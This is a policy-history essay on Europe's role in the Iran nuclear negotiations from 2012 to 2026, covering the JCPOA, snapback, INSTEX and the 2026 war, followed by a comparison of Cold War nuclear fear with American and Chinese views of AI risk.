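In 2005 the E3 had little of their own to trade with Iran. The EU gained something to trade in January 2012, when its governments banned imports of Iranian oil, with existing contracts to end by 1 July, and froze assets of Iran's central bank. EU countries had been buying about a fifth of Iran's oil exports. The EU also banned its companies from insuring Iranian oil cargoes, which affected sales to Asia as well, since European firms insured most of the world's tankers. In March the Belgian company SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, cut off the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list.

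By early 2013 Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency had each fallen by half, according to *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (Burns, 2016). The EU's share of this is hard to separate from that of the United States, which was threatening at the same time to punish foreign banks that handled Iran's oil payments. Both probably mattered. Sanctions relief dominated Iran's 2013 election campaign, and Araud believed that Iran's leaders had decided to negotiate because sanctions threatened the regime's survival, though he admitted he had no evidence for this.

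The embargo also gave the Europeans a say in any agreement, since no American president could lift it. When Russia and China drew up their own offer to Iran in 2012, the European embargo was the main sanction they proposed to suspend.

### The Oman channel

By 2012 Britain and Germany wanted to discuss letting Iran keep some enrichment, which Britain had refused to consider in 2005. According to Fabius, the Americans would not discuss what kind of Iranian programme they could accept. But they were already exploring the question with Iran in private.

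The Sultan of Oman had offered to arrange direct talks. Ali Akbar Salehi, then Iran's foreign minister, said they began during the American election campaign of 2012. In an interview published by Informed Comment (2015), he said the Americans were astonished at the first session and told the Iranians they had thought Oman was joking. Officials in Tehran who disliked the talks told him that Washington was not serious. American accounts begin with March 2013, when Burns led a more senior delegation to Oman, but ABC News (2013) reported earlier exploratory contacts.

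In Oman, Burns told the Iranians that the United States would consider a limited enrichment programme under strict inspection. Ahmadinejad was still president, and Burns thought the Iranians he met then had authority only to explore.

Rouhani, the former nuclear negotiator, won the presidential election that June and made Mohammad Javad Zarif foreign minister. The secret talks then became serious. Burns and Jake Sullivan, an adviser to Vice-President Joe Biden, held at least five meetings with Iranian officials that year. Four of them took place after Rouhani took office in August and produced much of the agreement that the six later concluded in Geneva, according to *How the Iran deal happened*, an Associated Press report carried by MPR News (2013).

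According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), Burns travelled in unmarked government planes and used back entrances. He defended the secrecy by saying that the United States and Iran had hardly spoken for 35 years and that publicity would have made it nearly impossible to start talks.

It is not clear when the Europeans found out about the talks. According to an Associated Press report published by WBUR (2013), President Obama told the Israeli prime minister in September, and his administration then informed the other five governments. Fabius writes that France knew nothing of the talks until the night of 7 November. He may mean that the Americans had told him nothing useful, since he also says he had concluded by early October that negotiations outside the group would be dangerous. In either case, the French learned of the draft late, much as they and the British had been left out of the secret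 talks on Berlin in 1971.

### France objects in Geneva

The six met Zarif in Geneva in mid-October 2013, with Ashton chairing, and again on 7 November. That evening their experts worked late on the terms of a six-month first phase. Fabius calls this work "only a façade", because the main American experts were missing. During the discussions Wendy Sherman, who represented the United States in the group, handed her colleagues a different, unfinished document from the Oman talks. The senior French official accused Burns of a breach of trust.

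Fabius arrived the next morning and told John Kerry, the American secretary of state, that France wanted five changes:

1. Iran should promise explicitly never to seek nuclear weapons.
2. The text should deal with enrichment in the long term, which Iran wanted to leave without conditions.
3. It should include a satisfactory plan for the uranium already enriched to 20 per cent.
4. Iran should make new centrifuges only to replace broken ones.
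5. Iran should suspend all work on its heavy-water reactor at Arak.

The British and German ministers took little part but urged France to be more flexible. On 9 November, after a tense argument, Kerry accepted revised wording on all five points and recommended it to the others. Lavrov criticised the secret talks and the ministers' haste, but he approved the text.

Zarif had expected the group to accept what he had agreed with the Americans. He protested angrily and hinted that Iran might end the negotiations. A few days later he complained on Twitter that the Western side had rewritten more than half of the American draft. Ashton and the ministers arranged another meeting for 20 November, and the six powers and Iran reached an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, early on the 24th.

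The final wording supports Fabius on the first two points. In the preamble, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*, Iran promises never to seek or develop nuclear weapons under any circumstances, and the two sides look forward to a "mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits". Iran also limited centrifuge production to replacements. France got less than it asked for on the other two points, because Iran kept some of its 20 per cent uranium as oxide and could continue some construction at Arak. Fabius was defending his own record, but the American draft would probably have been weaker without him.

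France made its demands as one of the six governments. Ashton could not have made them, because as coordinator she also had to represent Britain and Germany, which wanted to accept the draft.

### The centrifuge that Schmid dealt with

Under the interim deal, Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent for six months. In return it would get limited sanctions relief, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money, paid in monthly instalments because the Americans feared that Iran might take it all and then not keep its commitments. The oil embargo stayed in force.

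The two sides still had to agree on how to carry this out when Iran announced in December that it would install a new, more advanced centrifuge at Natanz. The six unanimously rejected this. Early in January, Schmid and the Iranian deputy minister, Abbas Araghchi, settled the matter with the IAEA. The machine could stay where it was, provided that nobody connected it to a supply of uranium, an arrangement they left out of the published text.

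The deal took effect on 20 January 2014. Diplomats used the time differences between Tehran, Vienna, Brussels and Washington to let each side act in turn on the same day, so neither had to act more than a few hours before the other.

Two months later Russia annexed Crimea. The talks moved to Vienna, where Russia continued to cooperate even though Ashton was also dealing with the crisis in Ukraine and the EU was imposing sanctions on Russian officials. She attributed Russia's cooperation to a common interest in the Iranian question. Burns called the Russians "constructive partners throughout".

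### Lausanne and Vienna

Mogherini, an Italian politician, became High Representative in November 2014, but Ashton stayed on for that month's round of talks, which ended without a final agreement. Over the winter, the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, and Salehi, who now ran Iran's atomic energy organisation, took over many of the technical questions. Both were nuclear specialists with ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

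On 2 April 2015, after eight days of talks in Lausanne, Mogherini and Zarif read out a joint statement on the main points of a final deal. The statement contained few numbers. The American government published a fact sheet with many more the same day, and Zarif accused it of spin. Each government could describe the agreement to its public in its own way, but the negotiators had three months to reconcile the two versions in a single text.

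EU officials managed the drafting of that 159-page text. Much of the work concerned single words. For one phrase, Ashton recalled testing alternatives such as "in reality", "in operation" and "effectively" with the Americans and Europeans, according to The New European. The last round in Vienna took eighteen days. Mogherini and Zarif announced the result together on 14 July, and the Security Council endorsed it unanimously six days later (United Nations, 2015, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*).

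### What Iran accepted

The main limits in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) were these:

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium in stock | 300 kg of uranium gas at 3.67 per cent, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Centrifuges at Natanz | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Fordow | No enrichment; 1,044 centrifuges remain | 15 years |
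| Arak | Rebuilt so that it cannot make weapons-grade plutonium | Used fuel leaves Iran for the reactor's lifetime |
| Uranium ore | IAEA monitors all that Iran produces | 25 years |

The limits worked together. The permitted 300 kg of uranium gas contained about 203 kg of uranium, of which 3.67 per cent, or about 7.4 kg, was uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran could not have made one from its permitted stock even if it had extracted all the uranium-235. It would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, and American officials estimated that this would take about a year with 5,060 old centrifuges. Before the interim deal, they had estimated two or three months.

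In return, the EU promised to "terminate" its nuclear-related sanctions, including the oil embargo, once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had met its commitments. The United States promised only to "cease the application" of most of its own, because many were laws passed by Congress, which Obama could waive but not repeal. Le Monde's interview with Fabius, published in English by Worldcrunch, put Iran's frozen assets abroad at more than $100 billion.

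### The Joint Commission and inspections

The parties set up a Joint Commission with eight members (Iran, the six powers and the EU) to supervise the agreement. Under Annex IV, the High Representative coordinated the commission and had to call a meeting within a week of any member's request, or within three days if the matter was urgent. The High Representative also coordinated the working groups on sanctions relief and on Iran's purchases of nuclear equipment, but had no vote on the purchases.

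The Commission normally decided by consensus, like the CSCE, but five votes were enough to decide on access to places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites. If inspectors suspected secret enrichment at a military base, for example, they would first ask Iran for an explanation, and this stage had no deadline. If they were not satisfied and requested access on 1 June, Iran and the IAEA would have 14 days to agree on a way to resolve the concern. If they failed, the Commission would have seven more days to decide what Iran should do. Iran would then have three days to comply, so inspectors should be in by 25 June.

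The EU's vote, added to those of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, gave the Western members the five they needed to decide on an inspection even if Iran, Russia and China all voted against. Opponents of the deal in Washington objected that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a site. The objection was weak for enrichment, because uranium traces are very hard to remove, but stronger for work on detonators or computer models of a bomb. Iran's declared plant at Natanz was watched much more closely, and inspectors could have daily access on request.

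### How snapback worked

The negotiators also had to decide how UN sanctions could return if Iran broke the agreement. Western governments did not want to depend on Russia and China, which could veto a new sanctions resolution. The agreement and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* therefore included a snapback procedure.

Suppose France had complained on 1 March that Iran was breaking its commitments, and nobody had agreed to extend a deadline:

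1. The Joint Commission would have until 16 March to settle the complaint.
2. The foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both would then have until 31 March. The board's opinion would not be binding.
3. The Commission would have until 5 April to consider the board's opinion.
4. If France was still not satisfied and thought the breach significant, it could notify the Security Council that day.
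5. Within 30 days the Council would have to vote on a resolution to *continue* the lifting of sanctions. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president would have to do so.
6. If the Council did not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions would return at midnight Greenwich time at the end of 5 May.

The fifth step reversed the effect of the veto. Normally Russia could veto a resolution that imposed sanctions. Here the resolution would keep sanctions lifted, so France could veto it and Russia could not override that veto. Araud, in *Snapback*, called this an innovative feature of the deal.

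Russia and China conceded a lot by accepting this, but they limited it in other ways. The returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed beforehand if those contracts had been consistent with the deal. The arrangement would expire in October 2025, ten years after the agreement came into effect. Only a participating state could notify the Council, so the High Representative, who coordinated the complaints procedure, could not start its last and most important step.

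Snapback was also too blunt for small breaches, because it would bring back all six sets of earlier UN measures at once. Iran had said it would treat their return as grounds to stop carrying out the deal. A government could therefore threaten snapback many times but use it only once. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September (JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, 2025).

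### Who brokered the deal

According to EUobserver's *From Solana to Mogherini*, Kerry gave Ashton the credit for the interim deal with a theatrical hug, but an Iranian official was less flattering about her. Ashton says she led the negotiations. In 2016 Burns spoke at length about how well the six had worked together and thanked Kerry and Sherman for it, but did not mention Ashton or any other EU official.

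Zarif's anger in Geneva is better evidence than any of these compliments. He thought he had already reached an agreement with Washington and that the other governments would sign up to it. He was wrong about France, but he was right that the central bargain, limited enrichment in return for sanctions relief, depended on the Americans. They conceded enrichment during talks in Oman, with no Europeans present. In the decisive months of 2013, Oman did most of what a mediator does. It carried the first messages and hosted the talks, and as a small neighbour of Iran on good terms with both sides, it asked for little in return.

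The EU had tried to do the same between 2006 and 2012 but failed, mainly because Iran was not ready to negotiate and the Americans would not say what they could accept. Ashton could not change either position. She succeeded when both sides already wanted an agreement and needed someone to deal with the details, as Schmid did with the new centrifuge. An American official could perhaps have made the same arrangement with Araghchi, but it might have been harder to keep quiet in Washington, where many members of Congress were looking for reasons to end the talks.

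The American and Iranian negotiators could not have finished the deal on their own. Iran wanted the EU to lift its embargo and the Security Council to cancel its resolutions, so it needed European, Russian and Chinese consent, and Burns thought that the pressure on Iran would collapse if the United States broke with its partners. Iran's need for European consent gave the EU a firmer place in the talks than Ashton's or Mogherini's skill as a chair could have. The EU chaired talks on a deal that Washington and Tehran had largely negotiated between themselves, but it was also a party to the deal, and Iran made its concessions partly in return for European promises.

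## How Europe lost its place in the Iran talks, 2018–2026

The EU lifted its oil embargo on Iran in January 2016, as it had promised in the JCPOA. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Britain, France, Germany and the EU said they would stay in, but Iran would benefit only if European companies traded with it against American wishes.

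### European law against American sanctions

The United States reimposed its sanctions on Iran in August and November 2018. Many were *secondary sanctions*, which punish foreign companies for dealing with Iran even when no American takes part. A company that ignores them can lose its American customers and its access to American banks.

The EU answered with its Blocking Statute, a 1996 law that it extended in August 2018 to cover the new sanctions. The statute forbids European companies to obey the listed American laws and lets them sue for any losses. Companies with business in Iran therefore had to break either American or European law, and the United States could do them far more harm. The French oil company Total said in May 2018 that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing. It left a large Iranian gas project that summer.

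A company could also leave without admitting why. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, whose parent company earned about half its turnover in the United States, cut off the Hamburg branch of Iran's Bank Melli. The bank sued, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that companies did not normally have to give reasons for ending a contract, though a court could make them prove that American sanctions were not the reason.

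### Why INSTEX failed

In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company in Paris called INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, to let firms trade with Iran without any bank having to make a payment across its border. For example, a French company might sell €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran while an Iranian firm sold €1 million of pistachios to a German importer. The importer would pay the French company through INSTEX, and the hospital would pay the Iranian firm through a matching body in Iran.

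INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of blood-treatment medicine in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. Cafiero's *Geopolitical Pressures Dismantled Europe's Iran Engagement* blames technical inexperience, resistance in Europe and Iran, poor coordination with INSTEX's Iranian counterpart and strong American opposition.

INSTEX also had a limit built into its design, because it could pay for European exports only up to the value of what Europe bought from Iran. The EU sold Iran €3.7 billion of goods in 2024 and bought €0.8 billion, according to Iran International's *The end of mediation* (2025). At that ratio, INSTEX could have covered little more than a fifth of Europe's exports. Buying Iranian oil would have closed the gap, but INSTEX started with food, medicine and medical equipment, which American sanctions already allowed.

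Most importantly, INSTEX dealt only with the payment between Europe and Iran. The French company would still have needed a bank to take its money, an insurer and a shipping line, and most of these had American business to protect. If a bank could earn €100,000 from handling an Iranian order, but with a 1 per cent chance of losing American business worth €1 billion, its expected loss would be €10 million, a hundred times its fee. Banks also remembered that in 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had paid the United States almost $9 billion for breaking sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

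Robert Cooper had seen the same problem in 2005, when no company would risk its American business for Iran. The three governments could promise to permit trade, but they could not order a private bank to finance it and were not willing to cover the bank's losses if Washington retaliated. Iran waited a year for the economic benefits, then began to exceed the JCPOA's limits in 2019.

### The last European shuttle

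The EU had one more chance to act as go-between after Joe Biden became president. In Vienna in 2021 and 2022, Iranian officials refused to meet the Americans directly, so the EU diplomat Enrique Mora carried proposals between their hotels. In August 2022 the High Representative, Josep Borrell, put forward what he called a final text, but Washington and Tehran never agreed on it.

Relations between Europe and Iran then worsened quickly. Iran supplied Russia with drones for its war in Ukraine. The EU imposed sanctions over the death in custody of Mahsa Amini, a young woman whose arrest set off mass protests in September 2022. Iran held French and British citizens on spying charges that their governments rejected. In July 2025 fourteen Western countries said in a joint statement that security services had foiled more than twenty Iranian operations in the United Kingdom alone since 2022, according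 to Iran International.

Oman mediated the nuclear talks that the second Trump administration opened with Iran in April 2025. Two of the five rounds took place in Rome, on Omani diplomatic premises, and the others in Muscat. The talks ended in June, when Israel attacked Iran and the United States joined by bombing Iranian nuclear sites. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Israel was doing the West's "dirty work".

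### Snapback in 2025

On 28 August 2025 the E3 started the thirty-day snapback procedure, which would restore UN sanctions. Their right to use it would expire in October, and they had offered to extend that deadline by six months if Iran resumed nuclear talks, gave inspectors full access and accounted for its enriched uranium. *The risks of the draw*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, calls this offer reasonable in principle but out of touch with politics in Tehran. Iran would have given up its few remaining bargaining chips just after the bombing, and the E3 could still have threatened snapback later.

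Iran agreed on new inspection arrangements with the IAEA in early September. Later that month it reportedly offered to let inspectors into one bombed site, and to report on its uranium within 45 days if the E3 permanently gave up snapback. The E3 said this was not enough, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September.

ECFR suggests that the E3 may have expected Iran to give way under pressure, been unable to win Trump's support for a compromise, or wanted to please Washington because they needed its help in Ukraine. The October deadline probably mattered as much as any of these, because the E3 would have had no threat left to make after it passed.

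ECFR concluded that the Europeans had used up their most powerful leverage. They can no longer threaten to restore UN sanctions, but they gained a veto over lifting them, which now requires a new Security Council resolution. In June 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said France would not approve one unless the terms of a final accord satisfied it (Reuters, *No UN sanctions lifting on Iran without France's approval, foreign minister says*, 2026). But the veto gives the Europeans less leverage than it would have in 2015, because Russia refuses to enforce the restored sanctions.

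### War and the June memorandum

In January 2026 the EU listed Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the military force that runs the country's missile programme, as a terrorist organisation. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck targets across the Gulf and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A drone attack also hit the British air base at Akrotiri in Cyprus.

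Pierre Vimont, who ran the EU's diplomatic service during the nuclear talks, wrote three days later that Brussels had become a "mere commentator". In *Europe on Iran*, Vimont (2026) complained that the EU's statement listed its grievances against the Iranian government but did not address the attempt to overthrow it. National governments then took separate positions. Merz thought bringing up international law was irrelevant, while others said the attack had violated it.

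The fighting stopped in April. On 17 April, Britain and France brought together representatives of 51 countries in Paris and offered to lead a defensive naval mission in the Strait of Hormuz once conditions allowed (Xinhua's *French FM urges U.S., Iran to reach deal, end unsustainable situation* (2026)). In November, Mohammed Baharoon, a Dubai researcher, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that the coalition "was never put into place", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (*Europe Not Helping to Restore Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2026)).

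Pakistan and Qatar helped broker a memorandum of understanding between the United States and Iran in June. Under its terms, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and Washington would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Britain, France, Germany and Italy offered to help clear mines from the strait and to lift their nuclear sanctions, but only after a final deal.

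The first high-level round of talks under the memorandum ended on 22 June at Bürgenstock, a Swiss mountain resort, with a joint statement from the mediators (The Straits Times' *US-Iran talks continue amid Hormuz closure and Trump threats* (2026)). Switzerland provided the venue, as France did for the Vietnam talks.

Fighting resumed in July. By the end of that month Oman and Qatar were trying to broker a compromise on Hormuz, but Iran still insisted that ships use a route it controlled (Eichner and Ben Ari, *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open*, 2026). By late August Trump preferred economic pressure to the original memorandum, and talks at the UN in September did not revive it (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

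### The deadlock in December 2026

European ministers still met their Iranian counterpart, Abbas Araghchi, in New York that September. The EU's High Representative, Kaja Kallas, urged him to allow free passage through Hormuz (Euronews' *Kallas urges free passage through Hormuz after talks with Iran's FM* (2026)). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, pressed him to readmit nuclear inspectors. Araghchi told Miliband that the E3 must answer for failing to oppose the war, according to the Iranian state broadcaster (PressTV's *Araghchi tells Miliband* (2026)).

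At the IAEA on 19 November, the E3 and the United States jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" by keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Inspectors had been unable to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium for about eighteen months. A day earlier, Russia and China, which had negotiated alongside the E3 in 2015, had joined Iran in arguing that inspections could fully resume only once the attacks and threats had ended (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

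On 1 December Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*). On 4 December the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven Iranian conditions. By then the American naval blockade of Iranian ports had turned back 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, sounded milder the same day, saying Iran was "ready for dialogue" (The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 280*).

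### Who was to blame

After the June memorandum, Momtaz (2026), in *Taking the Pulse*, asked eight experts whether European diplomacy on Iran was outdated. Nicole Grajewski of Sciences Po noted that Washington and Tehran both increasingly preferred other channels. On this view, the Americans pushed Europe out, first by wrecking the agreement it had coordinated and then by negotiating with Iran directly or through Gulf states.

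The Europeans had been excluded from first talks before, in Oman in 2013, but they came back in that year because Iran needed the EU to lift its oil embargo. In 2026 the main issues were a ceasefire, a blockade, shipping and American sanctions, and Iran could bargain over nearly all of these without Europe.

Officials in Tehran say Europe threw away its own standing. On 4 December the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, said Europe had not protected even its own companies under the Blocking Statute, according to *Baqaei* in the state-aligned Tehran Times. Azadeh Zamirirad, a German expert on Iran, also thought Europe had "sidelined itself". European governments had good reasons for turning against Iran, including the drones and the prisoners. But by 2025 they were acting as one side in the dispute and could hardly expect Iran to treat them as mediators.

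Hostility alone cannot explain Europe's exclusion, however. The United States has listed the Revolutionary Guards as terrorists since 2019, bombed Iran twice and killed its leader. Iranian officials still negotiated with it because only Washington could lift the blockade and the sanctions that frightened banks. Europe's failure to keep trade going in 2018 and 2019 therefore seems more important than its later conduct. Even before the drones, snapback and the European terrorist listing, Tehran had learned that it could not rely on European promises of trade without American consent.

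The more hopeful view is that a final deal will still need Europe. Vimont told Momtaz that the EU would be indispensable once the talks turned to lifting sanctions. Grajewski thought its technical experience could matter again if negotiators reached the details of enrichment limits and inspections, which the memorandum covered only thinly.

This is plausible, but it gives Europe more power to block a deal than to make one work. France can veto the end of UN sanctions, but it cannot make a bank handle an Iranian payment, and Sanam Vakil of the British think tank Chatham House noted that American sanctions would still guide banks, insurers and investors. EU trade with Iran is also much smaller than it was before the 2012 embargo. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute in Washington asked what would happen if the United States wanted to lift sanctions and some European capitals did not. The talks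 have not yet reached that stage.

### What Qatar and Pakistan had that the E3 lacked

The new go-betweens had access to both leaderships. In November the Qatari prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, met Trump and Vice-President JD Vance separately on the same day, and Trump spoke afterwards of "positive momentum" (Yeni Safak). Later that month Araghchi confirmed that Qatar and Pakistan were still bringing ideas and proposals to Tehran (Arab News, *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US*). Pakistan had been a go-between before, when Yahya Khan carried messages between Nixon and Zhou Enlai.

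Qatar and Pakistan also asked Iran for less than the Europeans did. Barrot wanted any settlement to cover Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad, while Qatar and Pakistan mostly passed on what each side might accept. Unlike the Europeans, they had not restored UN sanctions on Iran.

Neither country is neutral, though. Qatar hosts a large American air base, and Trump claimed it favoured keeping the blockade. In August Pakistan signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia and Turkey under which an attack on one counts as an attack on all. Iran accepted both countries as mediators anyway, so Tehran seems to care less about a mediator's alliances than about whether the mediator can reach Trump and is also pressing its own demands.

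Iran's neighbours can offer some things that Europe cannot. Hamidreza Azizi, another of Momtaz's experts, argued that Tehran now treats its nuclear programme, the strait and its armed allies as a single package. Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, has promoted a regional security framework for eight countries, and Business Today reported in October that a non-aggression pact might make it easier for Iran to offer nuclear concessions. Gulf governments could sign such a pact themselves, but Iran also wants fewer American troops in the region, which Washington would have to decide.

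Some European countries still played small roles. Nathalie Tocci, an Italian scholar, told Momtaz that Norway was quietly advising on how to manage the Strait of Hormuz in line with international law. Norway, like Switzerland, is outside the EU.

The regional mediators have not done better than the Europeans at making an agreement last. The JCPOA held for more than two years before Trump left it, while the June memorandum broke down within weeks because the two sides could not agree on who controlled the shipping route. Qatar and Pakistan could get both governments to sign but had no way to make either comply.

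## Fear of nuclear war and views of AI risk compared

A simple explanation for the Cold War agreements is that both superpowers already feared nuclear war, which allowed European go-betweens to succeed. On this account, a European government could help with AI only if Washington and Beijing feared the same danger from it.

### Agreements that came from fear

The best evidence for this explanation begins with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained through embassies, private intermediaries and the radio. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. Two days later, partly to save time, Khrushchev had Radio Moscow announce that he would withdraw the missiles.

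The hotline, which opened on 30 August 1963, was a direct response to these delays. It carried typed messages, because leaders speaking through interpreters might misunderstand each other. President Johnson used it during the Middle East war of June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. He told Premier Kosygin that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Otherwise, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

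In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. Their agreement is probably the closest precedent for the AI incident channel, though it was much more specific about what governments had to report.

Nixon and Brezhnev went further on 22 June 1973, when they signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. It committed their countries to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if a dispute anywhere seemed likely to lead to nuclear war. Brezhnev had wanted the superpowers to promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. That would have alarmed the West Europeans, because NATO relied on the threat of American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion. Kissinger secretly asked Thomas Brimelow, a British diplomat who specialised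 in the Soviet Union, to help rewrite the drafts. The final text made avoiding nuclear war an objective and dropped the promise not to use the weapons.

The agreement's first test came four months later, in another Middle East war. Brezhnev warned that Soviet troops might go in alone to enforce a ceasefire, and the United States put its forces, including nuclear ones, on higher alert. Nixon replied that acting alone would violate the June agreement. The crisis passed within days, but the agreement had not prevented it.

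These agreements show that the superpowers shared a fear and acted on it. They are weaker evidence that third parties can broker agreements, because Washington and Moscow negotiated them mostly between themselves. Brimelow's work was important, but he was helping one side with its drafts. Macmillan did push both sides towards the 1963 test ban, though Britain was also a party to it.

### What fear cannot explain

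Both superpowers feared nuclear war from 1962 until the end of the Cold War, but the Europeans succeeded as brokers only in some of those years. In 1983 many people feared war more than they had for a decade, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks. Because the fear lasted throughout, it cannot explain why talks succeeded in 1971 and collapsed in 1983.

Governments negotiated at the CSCE mostly for reasons other than fear of war. Soviet leaders wanted acceptance of the postwar borders, more trade and the prestige of a summit, while West Germany wanted divided families to be able to meet. Because the two sides wanted different things, they could make a deal in which each gave up something it valued less. Fear of attack mattered mainly for the agreement to give notice of military manoeuvres.

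In the Iran talks, Washington and Tehran feared different catastrophes. The six powers wanted to stop Iran from getting a bomb, while Iran wanted an end to sanctions and had reason to fear an American or Israeli attack. Russia and China shared the Western aim but worried less about the danger and more about setting a precedent.

Shared fear therefore seems to have given the superpowers a reason to keep talking and to avoid certain risks. It did not determine the terms of most agreements that Europeans helped to make, and the agreements that depended most on this fear needed the least help from Europeans.

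### Why the nuclear danger was easy to share

The effects of nuclear weapons were public knowledge. American bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and both superpowers then tested much larger ones. In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone. Soviet and American physicists made the same calculations about blast and radiation even when they disagreed about politics.

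Only a few governments had nuclear weapons, so it was fairly clear who owned them, and radar could usually show where a missile came from. By the late 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first, so a slight lead made neither of them safe. Nuclear weapons had no commercial use, so a government could limit them without giving up economic growth.

Most of this is not yet true of AI. No AI system has killed a city's population, and experts still dispute how likely the worst outcomes are. The companies that own the systems may not know what those systems have done. AI also brings in money, and officials in both countries expect a lead in AI to bring military power.

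At first, the United States and the Soviet Union did not easily see nuclear war as a shared danger, either. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan. The Americans wanted inspections before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs banned before they accepted inspections. The two countries set up the hotline in 1963, after both had built large arsenals and nearly fought a nuclear war. AI diplomacy may be closer to the situation in 1946 than to the one in 1963.

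### Four kinds of AI risk

American and Chinese officials both say that AI is risky, but they can mean at least four different things by this:

| Risk | Meaning | American officials | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A system does harm nobody intended | Proposed notices of incidents | Agreed to an incident channel |
| Misuse | People use AI to attack networks or make weapons | Their main safety concern | Listed in official guidance |
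| Loss of control | Operators cannot stop a system | Mixed; Trump has dismissed the fear | Xi raises it in public |
| Losing the race | The rival gets ahead and exploits its lead | Often outweighs the other three | Appears as anger over chip controls and unequal access |

The American and Chinese lists of AI risks overlap most on misuse. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for tests of whether advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and other weapons. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated that September, also warned that AI could help people make such weapons. Neither government would want a criminal group to use an American or Chinese model to start an epidemic.

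The agreement is weaker when the possible attacker is the other government, and misuse then becomes partly a reason to race. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

The Chinese and US governments sound further apart on loss of control. Xi said this summer that AI should be "always under human control" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The Cyberspace Administration of China has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Trump told a technology conference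 in September that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

China's AI rules do not prove that officials in Beijing are more frightened of runaway machines, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Officials use it for political stability and control of information as well as for technical failures, so a rule on AI *anquan* can cover a chatbot that criticises the party. China Focus' student essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) notes that between January and June 2025 China published as many national standards on AI safety as it had in the previous three years. This shows that regulators are busy, but not which danger they have in mind.

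The American position is also less dismissive than Trump's remark suggests. The Action Plan called for research on how to understand and control advanced systems, and Bessent wants to discuss with China how to keep human judgment in command. The two governments' clearest agreement came in Lima in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

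In Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding extends this principle to other military uses, but he described it in two ways in the same interview. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Only the first wording clearly covers a drone choosing a single target.

### The race

Washington's fear of losing the AI race affects how it treats other AI risks. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that when Bessent announced plans for an AI safety protocol in May 2026, he said the United States could hold talks with China because it was "in the lead". During the Cold War, the superpowers made their main nuclear agreements after the American lead had shrunk. If Bessent meant what he said, the United States might become less willing to talk as China catches up.

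In China, the fear is of being shut out of AI. In July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). These proposals would help poorer countries, but they would also help China win markets and get around American restrictions.

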